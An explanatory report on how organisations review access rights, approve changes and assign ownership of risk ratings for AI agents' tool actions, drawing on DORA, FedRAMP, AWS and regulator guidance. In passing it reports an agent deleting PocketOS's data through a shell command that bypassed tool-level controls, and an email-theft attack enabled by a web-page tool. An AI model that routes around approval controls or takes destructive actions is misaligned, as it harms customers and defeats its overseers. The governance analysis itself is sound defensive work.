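Privilege creep usually starts with a reasonable request. Suppose a payroll employee with access to the salary files moves to sales. Somebody adds access to the customer database on the first day, because the employee can't work without it. Removing access to the salary files is less urgent, so the employee ends up with both. Kern and colleagues, who surveyed the literature and interviewed six experts, blame privilege creep on incorrect updates and a common habit of granting permissions too freely.

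Failing to remove old access rights can be expensive. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) describes the case of Société Générale, a bank that reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee who had moved from monitoring trades to making them used access rights left over from the old job to trade far beyond the bank's limits.

An agent can collect permissions in the same way, for example when a company gives it write access for a one-off data transfer and forgets to revoke it. When people change jobs or resign, somebody has a reason to review their access, but an agent may do the same job for years without prompting such a review.

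### Reviews by the calendar

The usual remedy is an access review, also called access certification. The organisation lists who has access to each system and sends every manager a share of the list. The managers mark each permission to keep or revoke, and an administrator removes the revoked ones. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulations on company accounts, banking and health data require such reviews. In a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may have to check more than 100,000 permissions, and the next review may start before they finish.

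Sending out access lists on a schedule doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them. Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at five organisations, none of them a commercial company. One administrator sent out access lists every month. Two people who received such lists said they checked them only once or twice a year, although they occasionally found someone who shouldn't have had access.

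The interviews also show that a review can miss changes in access when the records are out of date. One administrator kept an index card for each person, listing the keys that person held. When somebody changed a lock, nobody updated the cards, so a card could show access to a room that the key no longer opened, and reading the cards more often would not have revealed the error. Similarly, a reviewer who rereads a high-risk list every quarter won't notice that a credential has gained access to another service, as the Google keys did, unless they also check the live account.

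At one university in the study, the administrator had linked the door-card system to the registrar's records. People gained access when they joined and lost it when they left, without waiting for a review. Six other interviewees described staff changes that nobody had told them about.

Better software speeds up reviews more than it improves them. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, found through interviews that reviewers struggle with the number of permissions, their technical complexity and unusual cases. They then designed a new review screen and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants. People worked more efficiently with it in five of seven tasks, but accuracy improved in only one task and got worse in another. (Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management*, reports similar results but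 gives the number of participants as 430.)

### Why reviewers keep too much

Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) studied a real organisation in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*. According to Baumer and colleagues, reviewers there revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Baumer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, who estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. At those rates, reviewers of 1,000 permissions would remove 12, although about 228 would be excessive. The comparison is rough, because the experts were not describing that organisation and nobody measured how many of its permissions were excessive.

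In an experiment, Baumer and colleagues asked 102 people, mostly students of business computing and IT security, to review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Exactly half the permissions were excessive, and a careful reader could identify them from a one-page document describing what each team did. The software preselected "keep" for a third of the participants and "revoke" for another third, and left the choice blank for the rest.

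| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions revoked (80 would be correct) | Excessive share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

Across all three groups, people revoked roughly 60 of the 80 excessive permissions and about nine that the teams needed. Preselecting "revoke" brought the total number of revocations closer to 80, but the extra ones mostly removed permissions the teams needed. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

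Two of the four researchers work for the company that sells the review software, and one of them also co-wrote the study with the 1.2% figure. Their jobs give them a reason to favour features such as preselected answers, but they reported that preselecting answers didn't improve accuracy.

Reviewers at work have more reason to keep permissions than these students did. Baumer and colleagues point out that someone who revokes a needed permission hears about it quickly and takes the blame alone. If a reviewer keeps an excessive one, the mistake may go unnoticed, and everyone who approved the permission earlier shares the responsibility. The same imbalance affects a high-risk list, because users complain about needless approval prompts but not about a dangerous tool that runs without one.

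The experiment is also relevant to ratings drafted by a language model, since a draft works like a preselected answer. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. When it was right, 17.8% of the permissions people kept were excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong. Reviewers therefore corrected many bad suggestions and overruled some good ones. A company can't assume that a human check will remove all of the model's errors.

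### How long a missed change lasts

A quarterly review is often thought of as limiting an error to three months, but that is true only if the reviewer catches it the first time. Suppose a tool's rating goes out of date on a random day, reviews take place every *T* days, and each review has a chance *p* of catching the problem. The first review comes *T*/2 days later on average. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to catch the problem, so the average wait is:

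*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

| Chance of catching it at each review | Average wait with quarterly reviews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45 days |
| 75%, as in the experiment | 75 days |
| 5%, the field revocation rate divided by the experts' estimate | About 4.6 years |

The last row is only an illustration, because it rests on the rough comparison above. It may also be too optimistic, because the formula treats each review as a fresh attempt, and a reviewer who has approved something once will probably approve it again. If each review catches only 5% of problems, a problem would go uncaught for about a year and a half on average, even with monthly reviews. Making reviewers more likely to notice a change, for example by showing them only what has changed, would help more than reviewing more often. Baumer and colleagues similarly propose limiting some reviews to new or changed permissions.

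Some companies instead check usage records and remove permissions that nobody has used for months. This avoids asking a busy manager, but a permission to restore backups may go unused for years and still be essential. Usage records can also miss powerful permissions such as PassRole, which AWS doesn't log separately, so PassRole could be listed as unused even if an agent relies on it every day.

### Assessing a change before it happens

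Control CM-4 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to do a security impact analysis before making a change, to work out how the change could affect security and privacy.

In the earlier example, a customer-records app's "search records" action gains an optional input that returns every match at once. An analyst would ask which data the new input exposes and which safeguards depended on the old limit of 20 records. The approval rule might be one of them, because the company let agents search freely when a search could return only one page. These questions are much narrower than "is this tool still safe?", and the reviewer can compare two versions instead of relying on memory.

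The analysis has to start with someone who knows the change is coming. When another company runs the service, that is the publisher, so the customer depends on the publisher to tell it about the change.

### FedRAMP's categories of change

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, has detailed rules on when cloud providers must tell their customers about changes. Under its older process, providers had to ask for permission before making significant changes. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting them send notices instead. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the old requirement had encouraged companies to build separate versions of their services for the government.

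FedRAMP (2026) defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the requirements for each category of change. The provider, not FedRAMP or the agency, decides which category a change belongs to.

| Category | Meaning | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular operations and fixes | No formal notice |
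| Adaptive | Not routine, but without risks that need in-depth assessment | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Likely to affect existing risk decisions | Send initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and final plans at least 10 before, then report after finishing and after verification |
| Certification class change | Likely to change the assurance level of the whole service | Get a new assessment |

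Providers must keep records of how they chose the category, and FedRAMP can ask to see those records. Each notice has to explain the choice, summarise the effect on customers and include the impact analysis. Notices must also be available in a machine-readable format, so an agency could feed them into a program that flags affected tools. In an emergency, a provider may make the change first and send the paperwork afterwards.

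Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, only transformative changes still require advance notice. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the earlier requirement as 30 days' notice before any significant change. Providers have been able to adopt the new rules since July 2026, and those that already hold a certification must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period.

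### Sorting three API changes

The following changes are invented, and a provider might reasonably sort the middle one differently.

| Change | Likely category | When the agency hears |
|---|---|---|
| A mail service replaces a faulty library behind "send email" with a fixed version, and the operation works as before | Routine recurring | It may not |
| "Search records" gains an input that returns every match | Adaptive or routine recurring | Up to two weeks after the change, or not at all |
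| "Summarise document" starts sending customers' files to an outside AI company | Transformative | At least six weeks before |

The library fix is a standard example of maintenance. The document change closely matches one of FedRAMP's examples of a transformative change: a new AI capability that uses a third-party service and affects customer data in a new way.

The search change is harder to classify. FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include feature improvements that take several weeks to develop, while normal improvements in a regular development cycle count as routine. A programmer could add the new search input in an afternoon, so the provider might treat it as routine, or decide that it doesn't affect security enough to count as significant at all. But if an agency's agent can search without approval, the new input makes it possible to copy the whole customer list.

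Providers can't see how each customer's agents use their services, so the gaps in their change notices aren't simply carelessness. Much of FedRAMP's guidance sorts changes by how regularly they happen and how much planning they take. Those criteria help a provider judge its own risk of breaking something, but they are a poor guide to what an agent can do with a new input. An agency can use the notices as prompts for review, but it still needs to compare tool definitions itself to catch changes that arrive without notice.

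FedRAMP's notice periods also suit human customers better than AI agents. An adaptive change can be live for two weeks before the agency hears about it, and an agent may use it on the first day.

### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on change approval comes from DORA, a research group that Google acquired in 2018. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), almost 1,000 people in software and related jobs answered questions about how their organisations work. The wording is in DORA's *Survey Questions*. Respondents reported whether a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change approval board, had to approve changes. They also estimated four results for their main application:

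- how often they release changes
- how long a finished change takes to reach users
- how long it takes to restore service after an incident
- what share of changes degrade the service and need a fix

DORA grouped respondents by these results and called the weakest 12% or so low performers. People whose organisations required outside or senior approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in that group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Its data also supported the idea that more approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

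DORA concludes that a teammate should review each change, with automated tests to catch errors early. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which draws on DORA's earlier surveys, calls approval from outside the team "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against formal approval than it sounds. If half the respondents had formal approval, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. Slow delivery also counts toward being a low performer, and waiting for a board slows delivery, so the figure partly measures the same thing twice.

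The result on failures is more relevant to risk, but the survey measured failures coarsely. The lowest answer available was "0%-15%", and the typical respondent in each of the top three groups chose it. If a board cut failures from 12% to 4%, the answer would stay the same. (According to one sentence in the 2019 report, earlier research had found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph reports no such benefit.)

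These findings are also correlations. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so failures could lead to approval boards rather than result from them. Large organisations were more likely to perform poorly. DORA suggests heavy processes as one reason, but large organisations have other difficulties.

None of the four results measures security. If a company accidentally let an agent read the payroll without approval, the service would keep running and respondents would count the change as a success. DORA's findings are a good reason not to send every update to a committee, but they can't show whether a security reviewer would have caught that mistake.

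### The case for independent approval

Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, a principle known as segregation of duties. It stops one person, whether dishonest or mistaken, from controlling the whole process. DORA accepts the principle and argues that a teammate's review satisfies it.

Teammates can spot security problems when they review code. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from two open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness, though this range doesn't show how many problems they missed. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), a study of two other open-source communities, recommends combining human review with automated detection.

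Review by a teammate may not be enough for changes to an agent's permissions. The teammate and the person proposing the change both want the agent to finish its work, and both may lack the same piece of information. In the earlier example of three AWS roles, a team could reasonably let its Build role use Backup without knowing that another team's agent could already use Build. A reviewer from the Build team would probably approve the change too.

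DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A general committee might also have approved the new link between the roles. The person responsible for the customer archive would have been a better reviewer, because the change gave an agent access to that archive.

Independent approval may also be worth having for rare, very damaging mistakes that a survey of ordinary releases can't measure. It adds little burden if a company uses it sparingly. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with delivery performance. The notes are a weak source, but the finding fits DORA's current advice to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny.

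DORA collected the 2019 data before AI tools wrote much code. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI increases how much software teams deliver but often reduces stability. Teams may therefore have more changes to review, and more faulty ones, than the 2019 respondents did. This makes automated checks more important, because human reviewers can't speed up as much.

### AWS's tiers for changes to agents

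AWS applies similar ideas to agents in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*. These workflows cover changes that a company makes to the agent itself, whereas the AWS tiers described earlier cover what an agent does.

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Small wording changes in a prompt, logging settings | Automated checks |
| Medium risk | New tools, restructured prompts, model settings | Automated checks and a colleague's review |
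| High risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, changes to safeguards | Automated checks and several approvers, including a technical lead and a business owner |

The automated checks run first, so people don't spend time on a change that fails them. AWS also tells companies to prepare a way to undo each type of change and test it every quarter. AWS gives no evidence that the tiers work, but they are consistent with DORA's advice for ordinary changes and keep independent approval for a few serious ones.

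Loosening or tightening an entry on the high-risk list would count as high-risk, since either one changes a safeguard. This seems excessive for tightening. A company that finds a dangerous tool running without approval should be able to require approval immediately and discuss the change later.

Combinations of tools are harder to assign to a review tier. In the earlier email-theft example, a company might see the web-page tool as another read-only addition and require only a colleague's review, even though the tool made the theft possible. A better test for the top tier is whether the new tool, combined with the agent's existing ones, lets it do something it couldn't do before.

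AWS also recommends a time limit, so that a change doesn't wait for days on an absent approver. When the limit passes, low-risk changes can go ahead automatically, while riskier ones go to a backup approver. But changes in the lowest tier have no human approver to wait for, so they don't need this rule. If a company applied automatic approval to the medium tier instead, it would let new tools through because an approver was away.

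The tiers begin when the company proposes a change, so no approval process starts if a publisher alters an existing tool or a credential gains access to another service. The company has to set up its own triggers for reviewing such changes, for example by comparing tool definitions, as described for the MCP registries, or by running AWS's automated checks for new access.

### What carries over to a high-risk list

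Access reviewers and people who rate tools answer different questions. A sales manager knows whether an employee still needs the customer database, but probably doesn't know whether "archive project" now deletes files and won't find out from a yearly reminder. Baumer's participants spent about eight seconds on each permission. That may be enough to compare it with a job description, but testing what a changed tool does takes much longer. A company that adds its agents' tools to an existing access review is therefore likely to get a quick "keep" for nearly all of them.

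The tendency to leave things as they are does carry over, so the default for unanswered items matters. In many access reviews, an unanswered item stays approved. On a high-risk list, a changed tool should lose its approval unless a reviewer renews it, as happens with content binding. The experiment suggests that a stricter default won't make reviewers more accurate, but it does change which mistakes they make. Here the company would get more needless prompts and fewer missing ones, and users will report only the needless ones.

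DORA's warning about large batches also applies to tool updates. If a company holds every update for a monthly meeting, reviewers may face 30 at once and approve most of them without much thought. Reviewing each update within a day or two, and letting software clear the trivial ones, gives reviewers less to decide at a time. Delay has different effects here, though. DORA studied teams delaying their own releases, whereas a customer can often keep using a tool's old functions while a new one stays switched off.

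Teams still need scheduled reviews to catch changes that trigger no alert. These reviews should start with the tools an agent can run alone, because an outdated rating on one of them can do far more harm than one on a tool that already needs approval. Reviewers should test these tools in the ways suggested earlier for DBHub and Railway, instead of rereading their entries.

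## Who should own the classification

A change alert is of little use if nobody has the job of acting on it. The owner of a high-risk list rates each operation, updates the rating when something changes and answers for mistakes. There may be no single party that knows enough to do this alone, as the Google keys showed.

### Six possible owners

The table compares six candidates, with a finding from the earlier cases behind each answer.

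| Candidate | Learns of a change first? | Sees permission combinations? | Bears the loss? | Can block the operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's product team | Yes. OpenAI's daily scan finds a new tool only after the publisher adds it | Rarely. Some of Google's own teams missed what their public keys could open | Little. PocketOS, not Railway, had to rebuild the lost bookings | Yes. Railway's delay covers every customer |
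| Publisher's security team | Not always. An outside company told Google about the exposed keys | Partly. AWS's policy guidelines treat PassRole as sensitive, despite its mild label | Little. Customers reported the large Gemini bills | Yes. Google blocked unrestricted keys from Gemini |
| Agent platform | Soon after. OpenAI scans public apps daily | Within a session. Waghmare and Sufi's guard stopped all 29 attacks in replays | Little. Cursor ran the agent, but PocketOS lost the data | Mostly. The PocketOS agent reached Railway through a shell command |
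| Customer administrator | Late. OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when a custom app needs review | Partly. The scanners Datadog checked missed 27 of 65 AWS routes | Yes, through the employer. Société Générale reported a $7.2 billion loss | Yes, where controls exist. Some ChatGPT apps offer "Disable new actions" |
| End user | Late. An employee may notice only when calls start to fail | Rarely. PocketOS made a token for domains that could also delete volumes | Sometimes. A Reddit user reported an $82,314 bill | In theory. Only 13.6% of Claude Code testers refused a dangerous command |
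| Independent registry | No. MCP's registry doesn't list a server's tools | No. Bharti's scanner rates one server's description at a time | Little. Users of Bharti's scanner carried the risk of 747 outdated ratings | Only the listing. A curated registry such as Stacklok's can turn a server away |

The customer loses the most if a product change goes wrong, but hears about the change late, after the publisher and the platform, which lose little.

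The publisher's security team is a better checker than its product team, because nobody judges the security team by how many people use a new feature. But it usually depends on the product team to tell it about upcoming changes.

End users should have some say. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, points out that an agent can do more damage the more permissions its user grants, and that users differ in skill and risk tolerance. Few users tighten the settings, though. About 17% turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's server, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Many of the others may need write access, so they aren't necessarily careless.

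### The case for the publisher

The argument for the publisher has three premises:

1. It knows what an operation does, and knows about a change before anyone else.
2. One correct rating protects every customer, so thousands of administrators don't have to repeat the work.
3. It can enforce the rating on its own servers, which receive every request however the agent sends it.

The publisher knows only about its own product. It may not know whether a customer keeps separate backups, which can determine whether a deletion is permanent, and it does not know what other tools the agent has.

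A publisher's wrong rating also reaches every customer, and publishers have a commercial reason to rate risk too low. Approval prompts make a tool slower to use, and a company choosing between two calendar apps may prefer the one that interrupts less. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction. StackOne promotes its labels as a way for agents to decide "what runs unattended and what needs a human". Accurate labels serve that purpose, but when the right label is unclear, the publisher's commercial interest favours the milder one.

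Publishers also have a reason to be careful. Railway received a lot of bad publicity after the PocketOS deletion and changed its API within a week.

The third premise is the strongest, but it supports having the publisher enforce the classification, not decide it. A charity may want its agent to publish folders of leaflets, while a law firm would never want its agent to publish a client's folder. A single rule would be wrong for one of them, so the publisher can offer a setting and enforce whatever each customer chooses.

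### The case for the agent platform

An agent platform sits between the agent and its tools, so it can apply one policy to tools from 20 publishers and take account of what the agent has already read. This works only for calls that go through those tools, and the PocketOS deletion did not.

A platform can also check labels on a larger scale than any customer could. OpenAI says incorrect or missing labels are a common reason it rejects submissions. In the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a notice that some labels "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and a read-only or destructive label, and says in its guidance for publishers that missing labels cause 30% of rejections.

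Checking that a label exists is much easier than checking that it is true. Anthropic scans each new server automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then choose some servers for a "Verified" review, based on how useful they seem to Claude users. A dangerous tool that few people want could therefore miss that review.

A platform may not be able to choose safe defaults for customers who never open the settings, because it doesn't know what their data means. For example, it can't tell that a folder called "Project Heron" holds plans for a merger.

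OpenAI uses the customer's plan as a rough guide for default settings. Its combined Google Drive actions start switched off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces but on in Business workspaces, the plan for smaller organisations. But a small law firm on the Business plan could easily lose more from a leaked folder than a university would. Platforms also compete for users, so they share the publisher's interest in fewer prompts.

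### The case for the customer administrator

A mistake usually harms the customer's organisation, so that organisation has the best reason to rate operations carefully. But the administrator, like the access reviewers described earlier, hears more about needless restrictions than about missing ones.

The organisation also knows which data is sensitive and what its agents are for, but that knowledge is often spread across several people. OpenAI warns that the administrator of a ChatGPT workspace and the Microsoft administrator who grants its permissions may be different people, and possibly neither knows what is in "Project Heron".

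Finally, the administrator can refuse an action that the publisher and the platform both consider safe. This is true only where the platform offers such a control, and using it well takes time. The earlier estimate of 30 new actions a month for a company with 20 apps left out changes to existing ones. If each app also changes eight tools a month, as popular MCP servers do with each update, the workload is:

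- 30 new tools
- 20 × 8 = 160 changed tools
- 190 reviews at ten minutes each = about 32 hours a month

Even if software cleared every reworded description, about 21 hours of review would remain. If 1,000 companies used the same 20 apps, together they would spend 32,000 hours a month reviewing the same changes. That duplication is a good reason for the publisher and the platform to do the first part of the work.

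A company can also allow fewer tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced coding agents. GovTech allowed no MCP servers in the first phase and is now gradually adding approved ones, starting with the design tool Figma.

### What official guidance and contracts say

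Recent guidance mostly holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for it, but is less clear about who should rate each action's risk. IMDA states that these organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. In its example of how to divide the work, leaders set limits on data access, product teams define requirements and security teams set baseline safeguards. The example doesn't specify which of them decides whether a particular action needs approval.

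The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. It doesn't specify whether the platform or the customer decides. The guidance also tells organisations to name the owner of the risk in their policies, and warns that outdated lists of permitted actions can give agents more access than intended.

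CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, calls for exactly one accountable party per activity. It assigns the main responsibility for safety controls during an agent's tool use to the agent platform, with support from the application developer. On platforms for building agents, the customer chooses the tools and sets the rules for human intervention.

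CoSAI also shifts accountability as people give up control. If a person starts each action, the user or the organisation is accountable for the agent's behaviour. If the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, the application's developer is accountable. If the agent runs mostly alone, the developer and the platform share accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. CoSAI's eight roles don't include a separate role for publishers of outside tools, although IMDA shows tool providers as a distinct group.

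The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposes an "Agent Owner" who is ultimately accountable for everything an agent does and can't delegate that accountability. This would settle who answers for a mistake, but the owner would still need other people to supply the information behind each rating.

These documents are guidance, not law. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy. But the case concerned a false statement rather than an action taken through a tool, and it did not settle how an airline and a software supplier should divide such a loss.

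Contracts can cover that division. IMDA advises organisations to agree with outside suppliers on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain. Publishers in Anthropic's directory agree to keep their connectors secure, respond promptly to security issues and describe their tools accurately. But they make those promises to Anthropic, and accurate descriptions don't necessarily give customers advance warning of changes. A customer could ask for a clause that requires the supplier to give notice before adding or changing an operation, including its effect and the scopes it uses.

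Two companies in IMDA's case studies name an owner for a particular agent's limits. At the Hong Kong company Terminal 3, the human resources director issues a new credential to the payroll agent before each monthly run. The credential sets which employee records the agent may access and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Each credential covers only one payroll cycle, so an old approval can't stay in force for years, though the director could still renew it out of habit.

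PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and human oversight, a risk team advises on tools and access, and the development team configures the tools and handles updates. This arrangement covers one agent with a narrow job, which is much easier to manage than a list of high-risk actions for a whole company.

### Dividing the work: "share folder with anyone"

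In this invented example, a file-storage service adds an operation called "share folder with anyone", which creates a link that opens a folder without a login. An accounting firm uses the service through an agent platform.

| Job | Who does it | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Label the operation | The publisher's product team, with its security team's approval | The platform assumes it is destructive and open-world |
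| Check the label | The agent platform | The operation stays unavailable |
| Set the starting default | The agent platform, which leaves it off | It stays off |
| Lower the risk level | The firm's named list owner, with the agreement of whoever is responsible for the folder | It stays off |
| Approve a single call, where the firm requires this | A person who is allowed to share that folder | The platform blocks the call when time runs out |

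The standard labels don't fully describe the danger. The operation, like sending an email, isn't destructive under MCP's definition. OpenAI's directory rules require an open-world label for tools that create publicly visible content, but a system like StackOne's, which records one effect per operation, would presumably record "write", the same as for "create folder".

The publisher should state in the description that anyone with the link can read the folder, including files added later. It should also require a new scope, so that agents' existing tokens can't be used to publish files.

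The platform checks the publisher's label by running the operation on a spare folder and opening the link in a browser that isn't logged in. If the folder opens and the publisher has labelled the tool closed-world, the platform holds the tool back until the publisher corrects the label.

The platform leaves the operation off by default for every customer, on every plan. IMDA similarly recommends denying new actions that have no approval policy. As a second barrier, the firm's storage administrator can turn off public links for client folders in the storage service, if the service allows this. An agent that bypassed the platform with a script would then still be unable to create a public link to those folders.

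**Lowering the risk level.** Suppose the marketing team wants its agent to share brochures. The list owner lets the agent share files without a prompt, but only from the "Brochures" folder. AWS advises companies to limit standing approvals to a specific command, input pattern or resource, and never to approve all future uses of an operation. Someone could later save client accounts in that folder, so the approval expires after three months unless the owner renews it.

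The publisher, the platform and individual employees may make the rule stricter but not looser. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, already works partly this way. According to IMDA, it can require new approval for a suspicious command even if the user has allowed similar ones before.

If the list owner is on holiday when a product adds an operation for creating public links, the agent keeps using the existing operations, and employees who need a public link create one by hand. After a week, the platform reminds a deputy, but it never enables the operation just because the deadline has passed. The firm gets some useful features late, and if unreviewed actions accumulate for months, staff may press the owner to enable them all at once.

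The arrangement is weaker if the publisher changes an existing operation instead of adding a new one. For example, it could let "share folder" accept "anyone" as a recipient. Under the rules for public ChatGPT apps described earlier, the new definition would replace the old one after passing automated checks, and the action would stay on. To prevent this, the platform has to treat the wider input as a new operation and block it until the list owner decides. If the publisher changes only its server code, the platform has no new definition to check, and the firm has to rely on its own block on public links.
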